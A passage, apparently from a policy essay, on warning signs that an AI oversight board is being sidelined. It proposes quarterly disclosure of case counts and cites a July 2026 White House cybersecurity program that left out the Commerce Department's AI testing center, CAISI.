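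The last row requires a rule in the charter. The rule could let the government keep the details of each case secret but require it to publish the number of cases every three months and give the full list to legislators with security clearances. Refusal to publish even the number would itself be a warning sign.

Orders coming from elsewhere in government may be the most useful sign that a board has been sidelined while its legal protection still looks intact, because a government that bypasses a regulator has no need to attack it. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate work on cybersecurity flaws. 张 notes in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* that the agencies named included the Commerce Department but not CAISI, the department's own center for testing AI models.
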